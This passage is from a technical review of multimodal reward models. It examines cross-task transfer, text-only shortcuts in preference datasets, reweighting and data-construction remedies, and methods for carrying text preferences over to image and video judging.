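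The form of the reward model's output is a plausible cause. Jin and colleagues' versions produce a score through a new layer, as HPSv3 does, while UnifiedReward generates text. But the two experiments also differ in base model, training data and test, and neither group trained both kinds of reward model on the same single task.

### The full mixture against the best narrower version

The version trained on everything averages 73.68% over the nine tasks, and the best of the narrower versions averages 66.35%. Jin and colleagues conclude that mixed data generalises much better, and their April 2026 conference slides call the gains from a single modality "marginal improvements". Those gains are marginal on average because large gains and losses on individual tasks mostly cancel out.

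Compared with the best of three narrower versions for each task, the full mixture leads by only about 0.4 points on average. It is 2.8 points ahead on text-to-audio, 1.6 ahead on video questions and less than 1 ahead on audio questions and 3D objects. It is level on text and image editing, and slightly behind on image questions, text-to-image and text-to-video. None of these per-task differences exceeds sampling error. Choosing the best of three after seeing the results slightly favours the narrower versions.

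A developer could get nearly the same accuracy with two models, using the one trained on generation to judge generated images, videos, 3D objects and edits, and the one trained on image questions to judge everything else. Together they would average 73.3%. In this experiment, then, adding other tasks to the training data mostly protects the model from losses elsewhere and does little to improve its judging on a task the data already covers. That protection is still useful to anyone who wants a single model for every task.

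Wang and colleagues found much more transfer. Their model trained on the full mixture beat the single-task models by 7 to 19 points on the single-task models' own tasks. The amount of data may explain some of the difference between the two papers. Wang and colleagues trained each single-task model on 10,000 to 36,000 preference pairs, plus individually scored outputs, while the smallest of Jin and colleagues' three partial sets has 74,000 pairs. A model with plenty of examples of its own task probably has less to learn from other tasks. Neither paper varies the amount of data and the number of tasks separately, so this explanation is a guess.

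Accuracy on a task can also fall when the task's share of the training mixture shrinks. Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 examples of video generation and raised the other three tasks from 10,000 to 30,000 examples each. Accuracy on the video part of GenAI-Bench fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, while all three other tasks improved. Raising video generation to 30,000 examples as well brought its accuracy up to 72.9%. These changes are small and come from single training runs, though both are consistent with an effect of the task's share. Generated videos make up an even smaller share of Jin and colleagues' full mixture, less than 4% of its pairs, yet the model trained on it gets only four fewer video pairs right than the version trained on generation alone.

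### Specialised models outside their own tasks

Reward models that other groups built for particular tasks have similar weaknesses. Jin and colleagues tested several of them on the seven of the nine task types that don't involve audio. The table below excludes ties and includes GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, for comparison.

| Reward model | Trained to judge | Text | Image questions | Video questions | Text-to-image | Text-to-video | Text-to-3D | Image editing |
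|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | generated images | 49.18 | 53.49 | 54.47 | 69.61 | 75.97 | 67.05 | 57.49 |
| HPSv2 | generated images | 49.18 | 55.12 | 51.58 | 73.70 | 73.61 | 70.45 | 60.87 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | answers about text, images and video | 68.85 | 64.19 | 74.74 | 51.47 | 68.24 | 46.59 | 56.04 |
| UnifiedReward | answers and generation, for images and video | 68.58 | 59.77 | 79.47 | 68.93 | 79.83 | 68.56 | 46.86 |
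| GPT-4o | no special training | 86.89 | 75.58 | 77.11 | 69.61 | 73.18 | 77.65 | 73.91 |

PickScore and HPSv2 were trained only on generated images. They do well on generated video and 3D objects, but no better than chance on text. Their failure on text comes from an input limit rather than from their preference training. Both are versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, and CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The text answers in this benchmark average 222 tokens, so neither model can read enough of a typical answer to rank it properly.

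IXC-2.5-Reward is more informative because it builds on a full vision-language model. It judges answers about images and video fairly well but does no better than chance on generated images and 3D objects, much like the version of MiniCPM-o-2.6 trained on image questions. However, it scores 68.24% on generated video, so a model that can judge answers doesn't always fail to judge generated content.

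UnifiedReward has the widest training of the four specialised models, but its performance still varies the most across visual generation tasks. It scores nearly 7 points above GPT-4o on generated video and 27 points below it on image editing.

These scores show where a skill is missing, but not that training removed it. UnifiedReward's editing score, for example, was slightly lower before its reward training.

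### Reasoning improves least

Transfer can also stop within a single task type. VL-RewardBench contains only text answers to questions about images, but UnifiedReward's gains on it are uneven. Accuracy on hallucinated image content rises from 20.1% to 78.4%. Accuracy on reasoning questions rises from 57.1% to 60.5%, or about eleven more correct pairs out of 318, which is within sampling error.

Other specialised models have the same weakness. The figures below come from Jin and colleagues' comparison.

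| Reward model | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 78.4 | 60.5 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 80.0 | 61.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, generative | 90.2 | 59.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, discriminative | 94.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 70.5 |

The five specialised models' hallucination scores span more than 30 points, while their reasoning scores span only 4. The best detector of hallucinations is no better at reasoning than the others, and all five are well behind GPT-4o.

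The benchmark's filter exaggerates the difference in gains because it lowered the starting score on hallucination but not on reasoning. It doesn't explain why the finished models reach 80% or 90% on hallucination and stay near 60% on reasoning. The training data probably matters more. About 99,000 of Jin and colleagues' 161,000 pairs about images come from RLAIF-V, a dataset designed to reduce hallucination, and they describe none of their other image-question data as aimed at reasoning.

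A reward model catches an invented object by comparing a sentence with the picture, but to catch a wrong answer to a geometry problem, it often has to solve the problem. Preference pairs can teach it to look for invented objects, though they are a slow way to teach it geometry.

The strength of the base model doesn't fully explain the reasoning scores. A stronger base seems to have helped UnifiedReward. The version Wang and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 73.6% on reasoning, 13 points above the original, although it scores 10 points lower on hallucination. But Jin and colleagues' generative model, built on the same Qwen model, scores only 59.0% on reasoning. Neither paper gives the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on this benchmark, so it's unclear whether one training method improved its judgment of reasoning or the other damaged it.

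### Judges that score each step

A process reward model is meant to judge reasoning more directly by scoring each step of a solution, either alongside or instead of the final answer. *InternVL3* (2025), a report on a family of open vision-language models, describes a process reward model called VisualPRM. It receives the image, the question and the first step, and predicts whether the step is correct by outputting a plus or minus sign. It then does the same for each remaining step in turn. The score of a step is the probability of the plus sign, and the score of the solution is the average over its steps. Best-of-N selection picks the solution with the highest average.

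Much of the work on these models concerns mathematics. *ViLBench* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can judge other kinds of reasoning, using 600 questions from five benchmarks, some about mathematics and others about everyday photographs or university subjects. Four models wrote candidate solutions, and each judge picked one per question. URSA, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on more than a million examples of mathematical reasoning, picked correct answers 30.6% of the time. The researchers' own judge, ViLPRM, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 73,560 examples, a fifth of them from outside mathematics, scored 31.5%. Three untrained models scored between 28.9% and 30.2%.

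URSA's million examples therefore helped very little on this mixture of questions. The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of varied data, because the two trained judges differ in base model as well as training, and a lead of 0.9 points is about five questions in 600. The test may also favour the three untrained judges, because they were among the six open models used to select its questions. Tu and colleagues chose questions on which those six models did better when scoring steps than when scoring final outputs.

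Tu and colleagues claim that judges trained on mathematics do poorly on reasoning that depends heavily on the picture, but they report no separate score for URSA on such questions. When seven untrained judges selected answers by scoring them step by step, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.0% on mathematics problems that rely mainly on text and fell from 51.0% to 48.9% on those that rely mainly on the diagram. This is decent evidence that step-by-step judges do worse on problems that depend on pictures, but it comes from mathematics problems and from judges that were not trained on mathematics.

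Broader training seems to help on some tasks. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduced Qwen-VL-PRM, which learned from a mixture of general image questions and mathematics. The paper reports that the model improved results on abstract and algorithmic puzzles, but helped less on questions that need specialist knowledge. The puzzle result involves less transfer than it appears to, because the training set contained many abstract pattern problems from the RAVEN dataset.

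An independent test of the 7-billion-parameter version was less encouraging. In *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, Baxevanakis and Yang (2026) used it on 4,651 school exam questions in eleven languages from EXAMS-V, a dataset covering 20 subjects. A vision-language model answered each question eight times, and its most common answer was selected by default. The reward model could change that selection only when no more than four attempts agreed or none gave a readable answer.

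With Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering the questions, the reward model raised accuracy from 65.60% to 66.05%, which could easily be chance. With the stronger Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell from 81.49% to 81.40% because the reward model corrected 51 answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Baxevanakis and Yang also used the reward model to guide the search for a solution step by step. This search used almost nine times as much computation as the simple vote and scored 0.39 points lower.

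The guided search may have failed because the reward model's scores were high on average, at 0.849 for reasoning steps and 0.962 for image descriptions, which left little room to separate good steps from bad ones. The model's confidence also did not indicate whether replacing the vote's answer was right. Its preferred solution led the runner-up by an average of 0.049 when the change was right and 0.048 when it was wrong.

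This result may have causes other than a failure to transfer out of mathematics. A vote among eight attempts is a harder baseline to beat than a single answer, and the reward model mostly received questions that were difficult for the answering model. In the guided search, the answering model worked from a written description instead of the image, so it couldn't recover details that the description had missed. The exams changed both the language and the subject. This EXAMS-V set includes 100 mathematics questions, and reporting their results separately would help show whether the subject was the problem, although so few questions could reveal only a large difference.

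## Text-only shortcuts as a cause of failed transfer

When Li, Wen and colleagues tested reward models on text answers about images from an unfamiliar dataset, accuracy fell by 23 points on average. They attribute much of this fall to text-only shortcuts. If they are right, some failures that look like a missing skill come from how a dataset's makers produced its wrong answers.

### Three datasets for the same kind of task

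The three datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, all cover questions about images and requests to describe them, but their labels were produced in different ways. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details added. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each instruction. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected versions became the preferred answers.

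Li, Wen and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the open vision-language model InternVL2-8B. They froze the image encoder and made a single pass over the data. No image appeared in both the training and test parts of a dataset, so a model couldn't do well just by memorising images. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
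|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averages 91.4% on the three tests that use a model's own dataset and 68.1% on the six that use other datasets. The losses are uneven, as the VLFeedback model does slightly better on POVID than on its own test set, while the POVID model does no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data doesn't explain this, because a model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions generalised about as well as the one trained on all 79,000.

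This experiment changes the dataset but not the task type. Most tests of transfer between task types change both, so a reward model trained on image questions could do badly on video questions because of the new dataset alone. However, the experiment doesn't show that shortcuts cause failed transfer between task types. Showing this would require a test that changes the task type but keeps the labelling method fixed.

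### Judging without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues tested how much the reward models depended on images by removing the images from training, testing, or both. Each model in the table below judged pairs from its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | n/a |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
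| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model trained and tested without images still picked the right answer in 99.5% of POVID pairs. The rejected answers in those pairs contain false claims about a picture, so checking the claims should require the picture.

High accuracy without images doesn't prove that a model relies on shortcuts, because some answers have flaws in the text that a good judge should notice, such as ignoring the question. But noticing such flaws should help a model on any dataset. The text-only models did much worse on the other datasets than on the one they were trained on, so much of what they had learned applied only to that dataset.

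Vision-language models that were not trained on these datasets also lose little accuracy without the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) prompted six models to compare answers about images, with and without the image, on VL-RewardBench and an older benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge. No model lost more than about 4 points on either benchmark, and two did very slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image. The researchers conclude that the models are nearly blind to images when judging.

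That conclusion is too strong for VL-RewardBench, where the judges had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4o fell from 61.12% to 57.92%, which sounds minor until one remembers that guessing gives 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a paper about models that answer questions rather than judge answers, offers a correction for this:

share kept without the image = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

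The correction can make a large difference. On BLINK, a benchmark of image questions, one model's accuracy without images was 83% of its accuracy with them. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, another such benchmark, it was 85%. After the correction, these shares fell to 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

Given only the text, GPT-4o keeps 94% of its above-chance accuracy (chance is 50%) on MLLM-as-a-Judge but only 71% on VL-RewardBench, where Llama-3.2-90B keeps 58%. The reward models that Li, Wen and colleagues trained with images keep 88% on VLFeedback, 93% on RLHF-V and 98% on POVID. These trained models therefore seem to depend more on text than the prompted judges do on VL-RewardBench, although GPT-4o's two results show that the share kept varies widely with the choice of test pairs.

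### How wording gives the answer away

POVID is the clearest case of a text-only shortcut. Suppose someone asks what colour a bus is. The good answer is that the bus is red, and the altered answer adds that a man with an umbrella is standing next to it. The model should reject the altered answer because the man isn't in the picture, which requires checking the picture. But if rejected answers often contain details that nobody asked for, the model can reject them based on those extra details without checking the picture.

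The bus example is invented, but Li, Wen and colleagues found this pattern in POVID. When they slightly reworded both answers in one pair, neither the full reward model nor the text-only model scored the correct answer higher. One pair can't show how common the failure is, but the result fits the POVID model's poor results elsewhere.

Length is a more familiar shortcut. The winning answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Ignoring ties, a model that always picked the shorter answer would be right about 68% of the time on POVID and about 32% on RLHF-V. A preference for short answers could therefore explain some of the POVID model's trouble with RLHF-V.

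Length can't explain most of the text-only model's success on POVID, since 68% is far below 99.5%. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced each test set so that winners and losers had the same lengths overall, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. Balancing the lengths in a dataset will still leave other clues in the wording.

Zou and colleagues found something similar in prompted judges, which tend to choose the more informative answer even when it is wrong. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair gave more explanation and detail, then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other, a difference of 59.0 points. Among pairs whose answers were similar in length, the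 difference was still 44.6 points.

Any imperfect judge that favours detail would show some of this difference, and favouring detail is reasonable on a benchmark where the more informative answer wins about two thirds of the time. But GPT-4o's score of 26.3% is far below chance, so it clearly gives detail too much weight. It often could have found the error. In examples the researchers examined, judges answered the question correctly when asked directly, then chose an answer that contradicted their own.

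Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one text, and then compare the original answers with that text. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.45% to 75.78%. On pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below guessing. BIRCH needs no training, but it roughly doubled the time per judgment in a test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B.

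### Measuring dependence on shortcuts

Even if a text-only model learns a shortcut, a model trained with images may not use it. Li, Wen and colleagues define Shortcut-Failure Degradation to test whether it does. They train a text-only model on the same dataset as the full reward model, from the same starting weights. They then use the text-only model to split a test set from another dataset into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong.

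Shortcut-Failure Degradation = full model's accuracy on pairs the text-only model gets right − full model's accuracy on pairs it gets wrong

If the full model scores 85% on the first group and 45% on the second, the degradation is 40 points. In the six tests on other datasets, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The full models therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as models that never received an image.

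The 39.5-point difference could also arise without shortcuts. The two models start from the same weights and learn from the same pairs, so they might struggle with many of the same test pairs anyway. Splitting the test set with a second model trained with images would help check this. If the difference were nearly as large, shared difficulty would explain most of it. Li, Wen and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from shortcuts.

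### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Their remedy brings the text-only model into the training process. Two copies of the starting model learn side by side, one with images and one without. For each training pair, the method multiplies the loss of the copy with images by

weight = L_text / (L_multimodal + L_text)

where L_text is the text-only copy's Bradley-Terry loss on that pair and L_multimodal is the main model's. The method treats the weight as a constant when it updates the main model, so the model can't improve its result by manipulating the weight. The text-only copy isn't needed after training, and the finished reward model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

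The losses in this table are invented to show how the weight behaves.

| Training pair | L_multimodal | L_text | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording gives away the winner | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Image is needed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Neither copy can tell | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Label is wrong and both copies disagree with it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

When the wording reveals the winner, the text-only copy assigns it a probability of about 90%, and the weight is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. When the image is needed, the text-only copy assigns the winner a probability of about 30%, and the weight is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. In ordinary training, the pair with revealing wording would have the larger loss, 0.7 against 0.4, but after weighting, the pair that needs the image contributes more than three times as much to the total loss.

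Li, Wen and colleagues also justify the weight with information theory. If both copies predict labels as well as their inputs allow, the text-only loss is about H, the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the text. The multimodal loss is about (1 − ρ)H, where ρ is the share of H that the image removes. The weight is then 1 / (2 − ρ), which equals 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. In real training, the weight on a single pair can drop below 0.5 when the main model does worse on it than the text-only copy.

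Average accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while average accuracy on a model's own training dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six tests. Because the models, data and tests stayed the same, these results are better evidence that shortcuts cause failures than the degradation figures alone. A control that gave extra weight to hard pairs in general would strengthen the evidence, since training on hard pairs might help for other reasons.

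The method also raised accuracy on other datasets by 6.4 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 6.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter one, and it made the 8-billion-parameter reward models better at selecting answers from 64 candidates. A larger model alone didn't solve the problem, since ordinary reward models trained on POVID did badly on RLHF-V at all three sizes. Dividing each image into more pieces to give the model finer detail helped the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced their dependence on shortcuts.

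About half of the original gap remains after reweighting. Some of it may come from shortcuts that the text-only copy doesn't catch. Some may come from real disagreement about which answers are better, because GPT-4V's ratings and human corrections aren't always based on the same criteria.

The weighting could also give wrong labels too much influence. In the invented table, the mislabelled pair's loss is about three times that of the pair with revealing wording before weighting, and more than eleven times afterwards. If the main model starts to memorise the wrong label before the text-only copy does, the weight rises further, for instance to 0.83 if the main model's loss is 0.4 and the copy's is 2.0. A single pass over the data leaves little opportunity for memorising, but Li, Wen and colleagues didn't test the method on data with deliberately wrong labels.

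### Shortcuts in generated images

Text-only shortcuts can't exist in the usual text-to-image preference pairs, because both images come from the same prompt and the two inputs are identical without them. A text-only copy of the model would score both inputs equally and have a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The weight would then be highest on pairs the main model already gets right, so the weighting would be of little use.

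The shortcuts in these pairs are in the images. Su and colleagues describe an image generator, trained using HPSv3's scores, that produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white one. HPSv3 seems to give higher scores to realistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt.

Li, Wen and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only copy with one that gets only the image, but they haven't tried it. Su and colleagues changed the training pairs instead, adding pairs with one image and two captions. Their reasoning is easy to write down. Split the score of image x with caption c into two parts:

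r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

where a(x) is the image's average score over all captions and m(x, c) is what remains, including how well this caption fits. In an ordinary pair, the images differ, so the model can lower its loss by changing a(x). In a pair with a shared image, a(x) appears in both scores and cancels, so the model can improve only through m(x, c).

Training the model more cautiously didn't work as well. Su and colleagues tried updating only a small set of added weights, updating only the last four layers, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones. None of these kept visual understanding near its original level without losing accuracy on human preferences.

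Pairs with a shared image make text-only shortcuts possible again. The researchers wrote many of the wrong captions by swapping attributes, reversing a spatial relation or changing a count by one. If a reversal produces a table standing on a cup, a model can reject the caption without seeing the picture. One of their five sources, ColorSwap, avoids this by using each caption as the right answer for one image and the wrong answer for another, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether a caption is right.

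The choice of altered captions can also affect a reward model in ways that a benchmark score does not show. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained two scoring heads on separate halves of the same collection of altered captions. The two heads scored the same on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

Text-only shortcuts might help explain why training on image questions made the reward model worse at judging generated images in Jin and colleagues' experiment. A model that had learned to judge answers mainly by their wording would have little basis for choosing between two images with the same prompt, so it should score near 50%, as theirs did. But they didn't test that model without images, so this is a guess.

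### Removing clues while building the data

Developers can also try to keep shortcuts out of the data. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that stronger models tend to write the winning answers in MM-RLHF, a dataset of human rankings of answers from a fixed set of models. A reward model trained on this dataset can therefore learn to recognise those models' style instead of checking the content.

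In their results, a reward model trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF shows this sort of failure. It scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a test from the same project, but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. One trained on 50,000 pairs from their own dataset scored 77.1% and 75.9% respectively. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, but the difference is too large to be chance.

For each question in their dataset, Zhang and colleagues pick one of six models at random to write all the candidate answers, so the winner and loser share a style. GPT-5.2, with access to a reference answer, scores the candidates twice, first as a group and then one at a time. The dataset keeps only the pairs it ranks the same way both times, which removes many judgments that depended on the order of presentation.

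Sometimes all the candidates are good or all are bad, which leaves no useful pair. If all are good, the same model writes a worse answer from a blurred or otherwise noisy image. If all are bad, a randomly chosen commercial model writes a better one. The second fix partly brings back the original problem, because the preferred answer comes from a different and usually stronger model. Varying the commercial model makes any one style less useful as a clue but may not remove the clue entirely.

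The researchers then added 133,000 image-preference pairs and five public datasets, including VLFeedback and POVID. They cleaned the public data by reversing labels that several reward models strongly disagreed with, keeping pairs whose labels matched their own reward model's preference, and using a group of vision-language models to judge the rest. They trained a new reward model on the resulting data and repeated the process. Overall accuracy in the table is calculated over all 6,128 pairs from the three benchmarks.

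| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, scored as a group | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| With extra good or bad answers | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| After removing inconsistent pairs | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| With image preferences | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
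| With uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| With cleaned public data | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

The final model scored 80.5%, compared with 75.2% for BaseReward, which was trained on about three times as many pairs. Adding the uncleaned public data raised accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench by 8 points and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. This is consistent with the model having learned patterns specific to MM-RLHF, one of the five added datasets.

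These results support careful data construction, but they don't isolate the effect of drawing all the candidate answers to a question from one model. Zhang and colleagues don't compare this with drawing candidates from several models under the same scoring, and they don't test their reward model without images. The results may simply reflect better labels, since GPT-5.2 had reference answers that GPT-4V lacked when it labelled VLFeedback.

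*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes a more targeted repair for a reward model that is already biased. The method identifies a superficial feature that raises the reward model's scores, adds that feature to the rejected answers only, and trains the reward model on the new pairs. This should weaken the bias, but too much of this training could teach the model the opposite bias. Models trained on POVID, which also adds something only to rejected answers, learned to treat the addition itself as a sign of a bad answer.

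The image-preference pairs in *DT2IT-MRM* are designed so that the wording gives no clue to the correct answer. The reward model receives the prompt and both images, and learns to score the correct sentence, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", above its reverse. The images are in random order, so each sentence is correct equally often. Zhang and colleagues compared this with Jin and colleagues' method, which scores each image separately against the prompt, by training on 50,000 image preferences and testing on text answers.

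| Training format | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 46.0 | 55.0 | 47.6 |
| Both images, with a sentence to score | 56.5 | 65.0 | 59.4 |

A reward model that was close to guessing on text answers became moderately useful when trained on the same preferences in a different format. Wording clues can't explain the improvement, because neither format allows them. More likely, the new format helped because it trains the model to score sentences about images, as the tests require.

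## Carrying preferences over from text to images and video

Text preference pairs are much easier to get than pairs that involve images or video. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of text answers, has more than 340,000 pairs. For *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) used an open visual dataset of about 83,000 pairs, the largest they knew of. Larger multimodal datasets have appeared since, including MMPR with 2 million pairs, but human-labelled pairs are still scarce, particularly for video. A reward model that learned most of what people like from text would need only a few multimodal pairs to finish its training.

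Preferences learned from text could carry over to images because a vision-language model processes both with the same language model. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projector converts them into a form the language model can process together with the text. Training on text changes the language model, which also produces the verdict when there is an image. For example, a reward model trained on text to mark down answers that ignore the question could do the same for answers about images.

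Text preference pairs don't require a model to check an image. A model trained on them could learn to reward clear, confident answers and keep doing so when those answers are wrong about an image. It also gets no practice at comparing images, and Jin and colleagues' text-only training left their model close to guessing on generated images. Another obstacle, according to *MJ1* (2026), is that visual information tends to fade before a model's final layers. To counter this, *MJ1* has the judge first write down what each image contains and then check the answers against those notes.

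### Adding a text reward model to a vision-language model

In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from text without any multimodal preference training. They started with a text reward model and a vision-language model, both derived from Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated how each model's weights differed from those of Llama-3.1-8B, then combined the two sets of changes in a single model. The merged model kept the vision-language model's vision encoder and the reward model's scoring layer. The only multimodal preference data they used was 400 examples for choosing the merging settings.

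On VL-RewardBench, the text reward model scored 38.9% and the prompted vision-language model 42.9%, both worse than guessing. The best merged model scored 59.7%. Its score fell to 44.5% without the image, so the gain didn't come from the wording alone.

The merged model's use of images varied with the task. The researchers had it pick the best of eight answers to questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 36.2%, well below the 48.2% from picking at random. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, where the questions depend more on reasoning, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 32.1% without the image.

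### The three stages of MSRL

*MSRL* adds training on captions and images. It trains InternVL3.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to judge generated images and video, as well as answers about images and video.

They distinguish two obstacles to transfer. The task gap is the difference in task structure. A text pair has two answers to a written question, whereas a multimodal pair may have two answers about a photograph or two generated videos. The modality gap is the difference between reading a description of a picture and receiving the picture. Wang, Gan and colleagues had already named both gaps and trained on text, captions and images in that order, but they used ordinary preference losses instead of reinforcement learning.

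Stage 1 uses only text. The model first learns the output format from 40,000 examples with written reasoning, then goes through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preference pairs. For each pair, the model writes eight judgments, each with reasoning and a winner. A judgment earns 1 point for following the format and 1 point for naming the labelled winner, and GRPO trains the model on these rewards. The vision encoder and projector stay frozen.

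Stage 2 begins with 19,442 multimodal pairs in which GPT-5 captions replace the images and videos. Two answers about a photograph become two answers about a description, and two generated images become two descriptions. This addresses the task gap by letting the model practise the new tasks while still reading only text. The researchers mix in about one text pair from Stage 1 for every five new examples so that the model doesn't forget what it learned there.

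During this stage, the model must also name the task type before it starts reasoning, and it earns another 0.2 points for naming it correctly. If the rewards simply add up, this bonus can't make up for choosing the wrong output. A judgment with the right format and winner but the wrong task type earns 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for one with the right format and task type but the wrong winner. The bonus probably stops mattering quite early, because the prompt already describes the task and GRPO compares judgments only within a group. Once all eight judgments in a group name the task correctly, the bonus cancels out. The ablations don't test this reward separately.

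The second half of Stage 2 addresses the modality gap through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. The model trained on captions acts as the teacher:

1. It reads a caption and writes several judgments of the same pair.
2. The most common verdict becomes the label, and the researchers discard judgments that disagree with it.
3. They also discard judgments with formatting errors and keep the most confident one that remains.
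4. The student receives the original image or video and learns to write both the caption and the chosen judgment.

This step needs no human labels, but when the majority verdict is wrong, the student is trained on that error. The student is also trained to describe images as GPT-5 does, so some of the benefit may come from GPT-5's better image perception rather than from text preferences.

Stage 3 applies reinforcement learning to 20,038 labelled pairs with the original images and videos. The pairs include 8,000 pairs of answers about images, about 5,100 pairs of generated images, 2,343 pairs of answers about video and 4,556 pairs of generated videos. The model now writes its own caption before comparing the outputs.

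The caption stage probably prepares the model better for some tasks than for others. A caption usually mentions that a requested object is missing, but it may well leave out a distorted hand or jerky motion. Judging generated images and video often depends on such flaws.

### Results for understanding and generation

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter MSRL model with its base model before training, and with a generative reward model that the researchers trained on the same multimodal preference data without the text stage.

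| Test | Untrained | Multimodal pairs only | MSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (image understanding) | 52.7 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (image understanding) | 75.8 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| ShareGPTVideo (video understanding) | 58.8 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GenAI-Bench (image generation) | 56.7 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| GenAI-Bench (video generation) | 60.1 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench (video generation) | 54.5 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

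MSRL beats the multimodal-only model on every test at both sizes, with leads of 4.6 to 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, its 13.1-point lead on GenAI-Bench video probably overstates its advantage. The multimodal-only model scored 68.3% there, compared with 75.9% for the 4-billion-parameter version, so the larger model seems to have trained unusually badly for that test. At 4 billion parameters, MSRL's lead on the same test is 4.7 points.

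The VL-RewardBench gain also depends on how the categories are weighted. The 9.3-point gain is an average over three categories, and about two thirds of it comes from general questions, which make up only 183 of the 1,250 pairs. If every pair counts equally, the gain is about 6.4 points. The 8-billion-parameter model improved most on general questions, by 18.2 points, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved most on hallucinations, by 15.1 points.

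The models in these comparisons differ in more than their text data. The multimodal-only model learned from labels without written reasoning, whereas MSRL added reinforcement learning, reasoning and GPT-5's captions. Removing one stage at a time gives a better idea of what text contributes.

| Version of the 8B model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
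| Without Stage 1 (text) | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without caption training in Stage 2 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation in Stage 2 | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without Stage 3 (images and video) | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

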